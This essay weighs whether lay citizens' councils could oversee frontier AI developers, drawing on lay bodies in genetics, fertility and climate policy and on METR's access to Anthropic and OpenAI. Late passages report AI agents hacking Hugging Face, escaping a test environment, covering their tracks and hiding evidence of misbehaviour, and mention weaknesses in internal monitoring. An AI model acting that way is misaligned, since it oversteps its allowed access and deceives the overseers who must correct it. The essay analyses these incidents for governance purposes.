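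Using the Habermas Machine to discuss frontier developers would also create a conflict of interest, because one of those developers built the tool that would draft the council's conclusions. The drafts could be biased even if the developer didn't intend it. Landemore cites an *Economist* comparison of 25 AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, and in some cases were more secular or individualist than those of any society on Earth. A council could reduce the risk by using models from several companies and publishing every draft, but people would still need to check the drafts against what members had written.

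### Is it only market research?

The newsletter Obsolete dismisses Anthropic's public constitution as little more than "market research". It objects that companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but not whether it should exist, and then decide for themselves what to do with the answers. On this view, a legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build AI that can replace human workers.

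The companies' own documents support much of this. OpenAI's list of questions for its grant teams included whether chatbots should give medical advice and how they should depict "a CEO". OpenAI explained that it limited the grants to model behaviour because it could test different versions of a model. But in the same announcement, it said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". The 2025 survey was again about behaviour. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not cover a company's governance decisions, and worried that it might distract people from those decisions.

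Landemore answers that public input can do more than make a company look legitimate, because in Anthropic's experiment it also produced a less biased model. The evidence is good, since the two models differed only in their constitutions. It shows that ordinary people can contribute something useful, but it doesn't refute the newsletter, because good market research also improves products. The dispute is over who chooses the question and who has to act on the answer. In each exercise, the company chose the question and didn't have to act on the answer.

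*Obsolete* also goes too far in asserting that no public would vote to build such systems if given the chance. That may be true, but none of the companies asked this in their exercises, so the results provide no evidence either way. Their samples would also have been poorly suited to the question, since Anthropic excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI and some of OpenAI's teams found that their online recruits leaned towards optimism. A fair test would need an organiser with no stake in the answer and a sample that included people who dislike or ignore the technology.

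Dario Amodei says he wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Obsolete points out that when he discussed a role for representative government in shaping Claude's constitution, he said he wouldn't do it today because legislatures are so slow. He has also said that joint oversight by democratic governments would take years. Slowness is a real difficulty, but it doesn't explain why the 2026 constitution had less public input than the 2023 experiment, in which Anthropic consulted a thousand people without waiting for any legislature.

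### How many exercises bound their sponsor?

None of the nine completed exercises required its sponsor to adopt any recommendation. The nine were Anthropic's constitution, OpenAI's grants and survey, Meta's two forums on AI, and the British, Belgian, Irish and Swiss panels. In three of them, a binding promise would have meant little because the sponsor was a campaign group, a patients' organisation or a university, with no power over AI developers.

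Companies or a government sponsored the other six exercises and could have promised more. The clearest changes they produced are the disability principle in Claude 3 and OpenAI's clarification about political content. Both are improvements that required little sacrifice from the companies. Facebook had promised more even with its failed voting system, which would have bound the company to the result of any vote with high enough turnout.

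## How have lay bodies done in other fields of contested science and policy?

Lay people have had more influence over genetics, fertility treatment, abortion and nuclear waste than over AI. The closest precedent for a council on frontier AI is a board of residents who spent the autumn of 1976 considering whether Harvard and MIT could safely splice genes in their city.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts, and recombinant DNA

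Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. When the technique was new, some biologists feared an altered bacterium could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for this work at containment level P3, the second highest of four. Several of its biology professors objected, a local newspaper ran the story, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, called public hearings. In July the Cambridge city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

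The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In his letter to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan wrote that he had rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would have spent their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also rejected a board of scientists, because the scientists were the people who disagreed and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without a fixed view. He therefore approached residents from different parts of the city himself.

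Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists the people Sullivan chose, including a structural engineer, a nun, a public health nurse, a doctor certified in infectious diseases and a social policy academic, Sheldon Krimsky. Three of the nine were current or former public officials. By January 1977 the board had eight members, and a former mayor, Daniel Hayes, had replaced the city's health commissioner as chair. None of the members had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day (2026). The board was a poor sample of the public, because one official had picked people he could reach and thought suitable.

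Sullivan gave the members two months, but they took four, meeting twice a week. The council extended the moratorium while they worked. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* counts 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and another 25 hours of deliberation, which comes to roughly three hours a meeting. The members could ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the universities' own safety committees, and could hire consultants if Sullivan approved.

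The board concluded unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, with some additions. The most important were:

- P3 experiments had to use a weakened host, such as a strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory.
- Laboratories had to test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics.
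- They had to try to detect whether organisms had escaped into their workers' bodies.
- Each institution's safety committee needed at least one community representative with no ties to the institution.

Scientists on both sides praised the board. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* quotes the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, as saying the members had educated themselves well and "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, but thought the weakened host was a precaution strict enough for P4 work. Hayes replied that using the weakened host added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher".

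Formally, the board could only advise the health commissioner. The council made its advice law on 7 February 1977, when it rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then adopted the board's recommendations by 9 votes to 0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines and the board's additions binding on everyone in the city, whether or not they had federal money. It banned the most hazardous experiments and created a permanent biohazards committee to review proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, which Harvard could easily have paid, but the health commissioner could also close the facility.

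The rules had some effect. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025), a history of these debates, quotes a letter in which the MIT virologist David Baltimore complained that the city had forbidden experiments that the NIH allowed. The board may have had a greater effect by preventing a ban. The council had split 5 to 4 over a short moratorium, but seven months later it voted unanimously for detailed rules, with the support of the mayor, who wanted a ban.

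The rules were harder to maintain than to write. In 1978 the city accidentally repealed them when it passed another ordinance, and by the spring of 1979 the biohazards committee had lost so many members that it could not enforce anything. The repeal came to light in 1980, when Biogen, a young biotechnology company, wrote to the city about opening a laboratory there.

Biogen then helped to revive the rules. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and Cambridge had already argued about DNA research, while neighbouring cities might be about to start. Another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up on a site in Somerville after 200 residents came to a meeting about it, met more opposition in Boston and moved to Cambridge in 1982. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but persuaded the city to drop a full annual review of its permit. In *Consensus from Controversy*, Feldman and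 Lowe (2008) argue that the country's most restrictive biosafety ordinance ended up anchoring the industry in Cambridge. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there, and the city's *Cambridge Biosafety Regulation* (2022) still prohibits work at the highest containment level.

The board's narrow remit had a drawback. Its members declared the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside their task, and almost everyone in the debate worried about accidents. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told the Crimson that they had ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. A council that examined only whether an AI model might escape could also overlook deliberate misuse.

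### A regulator with a lay majority

The Cambridge board was temporary. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which Parliament created in 1990, is a permanent body with binding power. It licenses and inspects fertility clinics, and nobody in Britain may do research on human embryos without its permission.

The 1990 Act requires a lay chair, a lay deputy chair and a lay majority. Under *Schedule 1 The Authority*, the chair and deputy chair may not be doctors, may not have worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, and may not have been directly involved in funding such research. Of the remaining members, at least a third but fewer than half must have one of these backgrounds. If the authority had 14 members, four or five would be professionals and nine or ten would be lay. The HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) also let the chair refuse to take a vote when professionals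 outnumber lay members at a meeting.

"Lay" therefore means only independent of the field, so a barrister or a plant geneticist would qualify. The health secretary appoints every member for up to three years at a time and may reappoint them, so they represent the public only in the sense of serving its interests. An AI council could use the same definition by excluding anyone who had worked for a frontier developer or funded one. This would exclude people with an obvious stake but still admit statisticians and security engineers.

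Ordinary meetings of the full authority are open to the public, though they may begin with a private session on legal or commercially sensitive matters. Members try to reach consensus and otherwise decide by majority vote. Staff deal with routine licence applications, and a committee takes the complex or controversial ones. Another committee tracks scientific developments, with up to 11 outside experts who can advise but not vote.

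The authority's most contested approval was for mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, contain a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in it can cause severe disease. Doctors can prevent a child from inheriting these faults by moving the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The child then has DNA from three people, and a girl could pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children.

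British law prohibited the treatment, so the HFEA could not have approved it even if every member had favoured it. In January 2012 ministers asked the authority to find out what the public thought. Civil Service Quarterly's *Public dialogue solving an ethical dilemma* (2015) describes an exercise with five strands, including almost 1,000 face-to-face interviews and workshops in three cities, where participants met twice. Meanwhile an expert panel assessed whether the techniques were safe and likely to work.

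The HFEA sent its findings to ministers in *Mitochondria replacement consultation* (2013). The government largely accepted the advice but acknowledged that many respondents had serious ethical reservations (Parallel Parliament, *Mitochondria replacement*, 2013). It then drafted regulations allowing two techniques. MPs approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 (UK Parliament, *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation*, 2015). Three weeks later the Lords voted 280 to 48 against an attempt to block them (UK Parliament, *Lords discusses mitochondrial donation*, 2015).

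Even then, the HFEA reconvened the expert panel before issuing any licences, as Progress Educational Trust's *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK* notes, and licensed the first clinic, in Newcastle, only in 2017. The clinic must still apply for each patient separately. Up to five members of the authority hear each case, with a legal adviser and a specialist adviser present, and no member may abstain. HFEA (2025) reports that the authority had approved 35 patients by July 2025 and that eight babies had been born.

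Parliament decided whether Britain should allow the treatment at all, and a body with a lay majority decides who may have it. This is an attractive model for AI, since elected politicians could set the level of risk the country will accept and a council could apply it to particular systems. The pace is less encouraging, as five years passed between the ministers' request and the first licence. A lawyer quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that the HFEA has approved a licence application* called the effort a "13 year journey" for the Newcastle team. Critics also complain that the debate concentrated on the benefits to a few families and neglected wider questions of public health.

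### Ireland, France and South Australia

Three citizens' assemblies on subjects other than AI had much more influence than the Belgian and Irish AI panels, or at least were much closer to a decision.

| | Ireland | France | South Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 99, with a judge in the chair | 150 | More than 300 |
| Sittings on the subject | Five weekends, 2016–17 | Seven weekends, 2019–20 | Three weekends, 2016 |
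| Question | What to do about the constitutional restriction on abortion | How to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% between 1990 and 2030, fairly | Under what circumstances, if any, to store other countries' nuclear waste |
| Answer | 64% wanted abortion to be lawful without restriction as to reasons | 149 proposals | Two-thirds said no, under any circumstances |
| Result | Voters removed the restriction in 2018 | A climate law in 2021, and a dispute over how much survived | The government dropped the plan in 2017 |

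Ireland's politicians had avoided the issue of abortion for years. When parliament set up the citizens' assembly, it required the government to respond to each recommendation. A parliamentary committee then studied the assembly's report, and in May 2018 66.4% of voters agreed to replace the constitutional restriction on abortion with a clause letting parliament legislate. The referendum supplied the authorisation that members chosen by lottery lack. The assembly probably made it easier for politicians to hold the vote, but it doesn't fully explain the result, because opinion polls had already shown wide support for some change. The assembly also discussed fixed terms for parliament, where there was much less public pressure, and no referendum followed.

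In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised that the Climate Convention's proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He rejected three of the 149 almost immediately, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit. The government said it had taken up about 100, at least in part, but *Reporterre*, an environmental news site, estimated in the spring of 2021 that only 10% had come through intact. The convention's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

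Macron's promise was probably impossible to keep. The question invited proposals on everything from insulation to advertising, and each one had its own opponents. Nobody had defined beforehand what counted as adopting a proposal, and the lack of a definition also made the success rate of Meta's Oversight Board hard to judge. An AI council asked how to make AI safe would run into the same problem.

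South Australia's jury had an easier task because it could reject the proposal. A royal commission had recommended that the state pursue a nuclear waste storage business that might earn tens of billions of dollars, and the premier, Jay Weatherill, was interested. The jurors doubted the financial estimates, distrusted the government to manage the project and pointed to opposition from Aboriginal communities. Their verdict wasn't binding, and Weatherill first suggested a referendum. But the opposition party had also turned against the plan, and he abandoned it the following June. The case is good evidence that a jury can refuse what its sponsor wants, but weaker evidence that the refusal alone would have stopped the plan.

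### How often governments take the advice

Famous cases are a biased sample, because people remember the assemblies that led to a referendum or a controversy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collected nearly 300 examples for *Catching the Deliberative Wave* (2020). Among the 55 with data on implementation, the authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of cases and none in 11%.

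These figures are encouraging but probably too high. An authority that followed the advice has more reason to record that it did, and the OECD had no such record for about four-fifths of its cases. Much of the work was also local, and a town that asks residents how to redesign a park usually already intends to redesign it.

Counting all recommendations equally also hides which kinds succeed. *Cherry-Picking Participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) tracked 571 proposals from public participation exercises in Spanish municipalities. Proposals were less likely to succeed if they were expensive or challenged existing policy, and more likely if they had support within the municipality. The most important recommendations on frontier AI would be expensive for the companies and, at present, contrary to American policy. A council should therefore expect a lower success rate than the OECD's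 average.

### One lay member among the experts

Adding a few lay members to a board of experts is a cheaper alternative to a lay council. American research ethics committees have done this for decades. According to Harvard University's *IRB Member Handbook*, federal rules require a committee to have at least five members, including one with no connection to the institution and one whose main concerns are not scientific. At Harvard, the non-scientist must attend every meeting.

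Few researchers have measured what these members add. Sengupta and Lo (2003) interviewed a small group, many of whom saw it as their job to make consent forms understandable to patients. Some felt that the scientists didn't take them seriously. Lidz and colleagues (2012) recorded committee meetings at leading medical centres and found that lay members generally contributed less than the others when assigned to review a study, but paid more attention to confidentiality.

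The Cambridge board and the HFEA both had a majority of lay members, who could set the agenda and call on experts. A lone outsider on an ethics committee, by contrast, comments on what the scientists have written. No experiment has isolated the effect of the number of lay members, but one or two public seats on a developer's safety committee would probably improve the explanations of its decisions without changing the decisions themselves.

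### What AI lacks

The Cambridge board, the Irish assembly and the South Australian jury each had a definite question to answer and a public authority that could act on the answer. Cambridge could close a laboratory, the Irish parliament could call a referendum, and the South Australian government could decline to build a storage site. An AI council could also be given a definite question, such as whether a company had done enough to start a particular training run. It would be harder to find anyone with the power to act on the answer, since no American agency can currently block such a run.

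Delay also favoured caution in Cambridge, Britain and South Australia. Harvard and MIT could not do the disputed experiments until the Cambridge board had finished, so they had good reason to help it. Their scientists set up stalls in the street and showed city representatives around their laboratories. In Britain, mitochondrial donation remained illegal until Parliament acted, and foreign waste could not enter South Australia without the state's consent. An American AI company, by contrast, can carry on until somebody stops it. If a council took four months to report on a model, the model might already be on sale.

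AI companies can also move much of their work. Cambridge had the same problem. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard scientist and one of Biogen's founders, did important gene cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British military research site, because he feared that the city's rules would delay him. During the council's final debate, one member said that if scientists couldn't work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. She was arguing for allowing the research under rules, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

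Biogen's later choice of Cambridge suggests that the threat to leave is often exaggerated. Companies will accept strict rules to be near the right people, and many of the best AI researchers live around San Francisco. But Biogen's bacteria had to be in the same building as its scientists, while an AI company can keep its staff in California and train its models in another state or abroad. To achieve much, a rule would have to apply to the company wherever it trained its models, not just to a building.

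The companies' wealth is another difficulty. Vellucci, who had wanted to ban recombinant DNA, came to like the taxes and jobs that biotechnology brought. Scheffler reports that before a vote on the Genetics Institute's new site, Vellucci privately told its chief executive that he would "roast" the company in public but wanted it in Cambridge. The review board, by contrast, had said in its report that the universities' possible loss of money or researchers was "never an issue in the deliberations". This is a good argument for lay members, who don't have to balance a city's budget. But frontier developers are far richer than Biogen was, and can put far more pressure on the politicians who would have to act on a council's advice. It helps a little that there are so few of them, since a council could examine half a dozen companies more thoroughly than Cambridge can examine 130.

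International rivalry matters most for decisions about pace. While Britain was still deciding how to license mitochondrial donation, a New York clinic went to Mexico, where no rule forbade the treatment, and a baby was born in 2016. Britain lost a scientific first, but this put nobody there in more danger. A country that delays its own AI models may still be exposed to a rival's and have weaker defences against them. None of the lay bodies described here had to ask its government to accept a military disadvantage.

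## Can lay members judge frontier AI in time and with enough information?

The Cambridge board could ask for laboratory plans and take four months over its report. A council on frontier AI would have a harder subject, less access and less time, so critics can reasonably doubt that its members would understand the evidence, see enough of it, or decide before it went out of date. How much each doubt matters depends on what the council has to do.

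### Which judgements need an expert

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks that people often group together as AI governance. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Task | Example | Does it suit lay members? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting values | How much risk of a disaster is acceptable in return for faster medical research? | Yes |
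| Diagnosing an incident | How did the agents get out of their testing environment? | No |
| Choosing an emergency response | Should the company shut the model down tonight? | Only by setting limits beforehand |
| Reviewing conduct afterwards | Did the company and the officials stay within those limits? | Yes |

Lay members are well suited to questions of values because technical training doesn't teach anyone how much danger people should have to bear for someone else's benefit. An engineer may know better than a bus driver how likely a model is to escape, but has no better claim to decide what chance of escape is tolerable. These questions also don't have to be settled overnight, so slow discussion does no harm and may improve the answer.

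Lay members are also suited to reviewing a company's conduct after an event. By then specialists have worked out what happened, and the members can compare it with what the company had promised. Jurors do something similar when they decide whether a surgeon was negligent.

Lay members would probably struggle to diagnose an AI incident. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two nonprofits investigated. They were Redwood Research and Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data they had received, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. A panel of residents would probably not have known that anything was missing.

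In an emergency, officials have to act before an assembly could meet. Xiyue proposes that the assembly decide in advance what officials may do.

### Value choices inside the estimates

This division assumes that experts can establish the facts and leave the values to the council. In a simple case they can. Suppose releasing a model has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that does harm *L*, while delaying the release would do harm *C*. Delay is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C/L*. If the council thinks the disaster would be 200 times as bad as the delay, it should want a delay whenever the experts put *p* above 0.5%.

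Estimating *p* involves value judgements. Someone has to decide which harms count as a disaster, how many years ahead to look, and whether to treat an untested danger as small or as unknown. For example, METR's best guess in November 2026 was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate. A year of work at Anthropic may therefore now bring about 16 months of progress at the old pace, or three years. A planner who uses the middle figure is making a value judgement, because they accept the chance of being badly wrong in the more dangerous direction.

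The best remedy is for experts to give the council several estimates, each with its assumptions, and let the members decide which kind of error they would rather risk. Members would also need an adviser to point out where an estimate relies on an assumption instead of evidence.

Lay members could find some technical faults themselves. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Several of its complaints were about a staff survey's sample size, framing and imprecise questions. Lay members do not need to understand machine learning to ask how many people answered a survey. METR also thought the argument left out a way in which AI research might accelerate, and lay members would probably have missed that too.

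### What METR saw and what the public could read

Even a council that can understand the evidence needs access to it, and the developer currently decides who gets that access. The best recent test of this arrangement is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of the change came from AI doing research, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report on this work at length, says they had access to evidence including test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with important staff. Anthropic withheld a small number of items as too sensitive.

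Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the company's own index of test scores. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

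METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, which they did. According to Infobae, METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. That reliance matters more than usual because researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence, so another qualified reader might have reached a different conclusion.

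Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a good one, since explaining how to speed up AI research could increase the danger METR was trying to measure. But a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything about its research, and readers of the public version can't tell whether Anthropic applied it too broadly.

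A council that relied on the company's own publications would have done worse. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other nonpublic data. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena METR's full report, but a council with a legal right to read it would not have to wait for Congress.

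### Evaluators who enter by invitation

Few lay councils could do such an assessment themselves, so most would depend on evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company compared its arrangements to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. However, a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

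Anthropic has three tiers of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

- **Narrow reviews.** The evaluator studies one subject and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on these terms.
- **Wider information.** The evaluator may publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact certain material, and the evaluator can dispute the redactions publicly.
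- **Employee-level access.** Publication rights are similar, but evaluators also get company computers, office space and internal systems. Only METR has this, for six of its staff. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits.

These terms are better than what the companies recently wanted. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text of reports.

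METR's record is reassuring about its honesty. It takes donations rather than fees, has publicly contradicted Anthropic, and raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. But it needs the companies' permission to come back. METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face hack. They stood by the findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. Smaller investigators with less funding probably feel this pressure more.

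Companies can also decline outside testing. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A council would be in a much stronger position if it chose the evaluators itself and received their full reports, whether or not the developer liked them.

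### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders also learn a lot from a company's staff, who know which documents to ask for. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, says the company told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he attributed his firing to his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing intellectual property, and the researchers' letter to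 OpenAI says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang says the company dismissed her over access to an executive's email. She says she had needed the access for work and later could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said an internal investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter covered. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was extremely forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question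 the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that there were multiple violations and that they extended beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this, because the company has not published its evidence. Its reluctance is normal in employment disputes and may protect the three researchers as well as the company. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but there was no public sign of that by late October. On 22 October, METR published the results of three weeks of tests on OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new weaknesses, though some of that work may have been done before the dismissals.

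The case is a problem for a council even if OpenAI is right about every detail, because staff who can't tell which conversations with outsiders are allowed will say less. A council would need a written rule on what employees may tell it and a way to talk to them without a manager in the room. METR has proposed private staff interviews, and more than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking for protection against retaliation.

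### Secrets and lay members

American courts offer a partial precedent for showing confidential material to people drawn by lottery, which developers would say they can't do. When a criminal trial involves classified information, court security rules do not require jurors to have a security clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)*. A security officer helps the court handle the material, and the court provides a secure place for proceedings.

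The comparison to a jury is limited because a jury hears one case, while a standing council would see secrets for years and foreign spies would soon learn its members' names. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and someone later probed its systems systematically. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either case, but a council with a smaller technical staff might not protect its secrets as well.

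Separating hazardous details from commercial ones would help. Members deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release need to know how much it would help someone make a pathogen, but they don't need the instructions. Commercial secrets are harder to handle, because the same figure may be valuable to a rival and essential for judging risk. A source with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions.

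METR has developed a sensible way to judge these disputes. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and considered the scope of the redactions, whether the stated reasons for them were good, whether they balanced the company's interests and the public's reasonably, and whether the missing material was important to the conclusion. A council could have a few cleared members and a technical adviser do the same, then tell the others whether the gaps mattered. Most members would still have to trust a handful of colleagues, as most of the EU's Scientific Panel must, but the developer would not have chosen those colleagues.

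### When four months is too long

Ireland's jury on AI in healthcare took about as long as the Cambridge board. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that pace, a jury that began studying the first model in July would have reported at about the time Anthropic finished the third.

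Experts have trouble keeping up too. The documentation for one Anthropic model, released about six weeks before METR's assessment, put the acceleration in AI progress at at least 1.5 times. A later model's documentation put it at 1.7, and METR's figure was 1.9 because it included newer models that the public had not seen. If progress has doubled in speed, AI now changes as much during four months of deliberation as it used to in eight.

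Part of the delay comes from having to recruit each new assembly's members and teach them the subject before they can discuss it. A standing council would do this once and then train only replacements. Paris, Brussels and Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, have permanent citizens' assemblies, according to notes for the podcast Denizen. However, members who spend years with developers' staff may come to share their views. Replacing a third of the members each year would keep some experienced people on the council while preventing anyone from serving for long.

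Even trained members can't deliberate properly on every model, so they would need to agree on limits beforehand. A council might decide in January that no company may let a model run research on its successor until an outside evaluator has shown that people can detect and stop it. If a company wants to do this in June, the evaluator only has to check whether it has met that condition. Such limits need precise wording. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Ajeya Cotra of METR judged from her colleagues' report that the company had already crossed it. A doubling of speed seems dramatic enough, but a number in the policy would have left less to argue about. Numerical limits can also fail, because developers can train models to do well on a known test, and tests go out of date.

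No list of limits will anticipate every emergency, so the council could give an official power to halt a model at short notice for, say, 14 days. The order would then lapse unless a small duty panel of members renewed it, and the full council would later examine whether the official had good grounds. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted about that long, so a halt of this length is feasible. The official should not be able to waive the council's limits, because a company can resume work after a needless halt, with some loss of money and time, but can't recover a model once copies have spread.

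### A consultation run through chatbots

Landemore's more ambitious answer to the problem of time is a proposal for three tiers that run at different speeds. She would prefer several years of in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, but doubts that the world has that long.

OpenAI, Google and Meta would consult the public through their chatbots, each with close to a billion users, asking what people want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI. The models would show where regions disagree, for example over privacy and economic development, instead of averaging the answers.

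In an online deliberation, people around the world would talk to one another in real time, with AI systems as facilitators, and would correct or replace parts of the draft. Meta tried something similar on a modest scale in 2022, when nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in its virtual reality products.

Countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible. A global assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

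If AI advanced too quickly for the slower tiers, people would at least have the fastest tier's draft. Landemore compares the finished constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners invoke against violators.

She acknowledges the plan's weaknesses. Chatbot users may not be representative of humanity, which would limit the draft's legitimacy. The models might impose their own values on people's answers and understate moral differences. If one model wrote one draft, outsiders would have no independent record to check it against, and the laboratory that built the model would have an interest in the result. Several models arguing with one another would leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned, but a few companies would still control them all.

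Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. Those corrections often took more than a century, though, and she proposed her plan because there may be very little time. A first draft also has an advantage over later ones, because people tend to argue about the text in front of them. If the slower tiers never happened, the world would have a constitution for AI that AI companies had collected, summarised and drafted.

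The plan also covers only part of the council's work. Members could use it to learn what a large part of the world values, which would help them set limits. They would still need people to read evidence every week to determine whether a company's next model had stayed within those limits.

### AI systems as the council's staff

AI models could do much of that reading. A council with few staff would receive long risk reports, evaluators' reviews, incident logs and thousands of public comments. A model could summarise them, explain technical passages at the level each member needed, and translate for members who share no language. It could also compare a developer's latest safety policy with last year's and list every promise missing from the new one, which is tedious work that people do badly. Landemore used Claude to test some of the claims in her article, according to a disclosure by the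 magazine that published it.

The best AI models for writing the council's summaries come from the companies it would oversee. A summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true, and lay members are the readers least able to notice. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, because a model trained to follow its developer's view of safety may treat that view as the reasonable one. The same concern applies to the Habermas Machine.

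Relying on AI summaries would be riskier still in incident reviews. KJZZ reports that OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks during the summer's hacks, and in October METR warned that AI systems were starting to hide evidence of misbehaviour. A council should not ask a model to summarise the logs of an incident in which copies of the same model took part.

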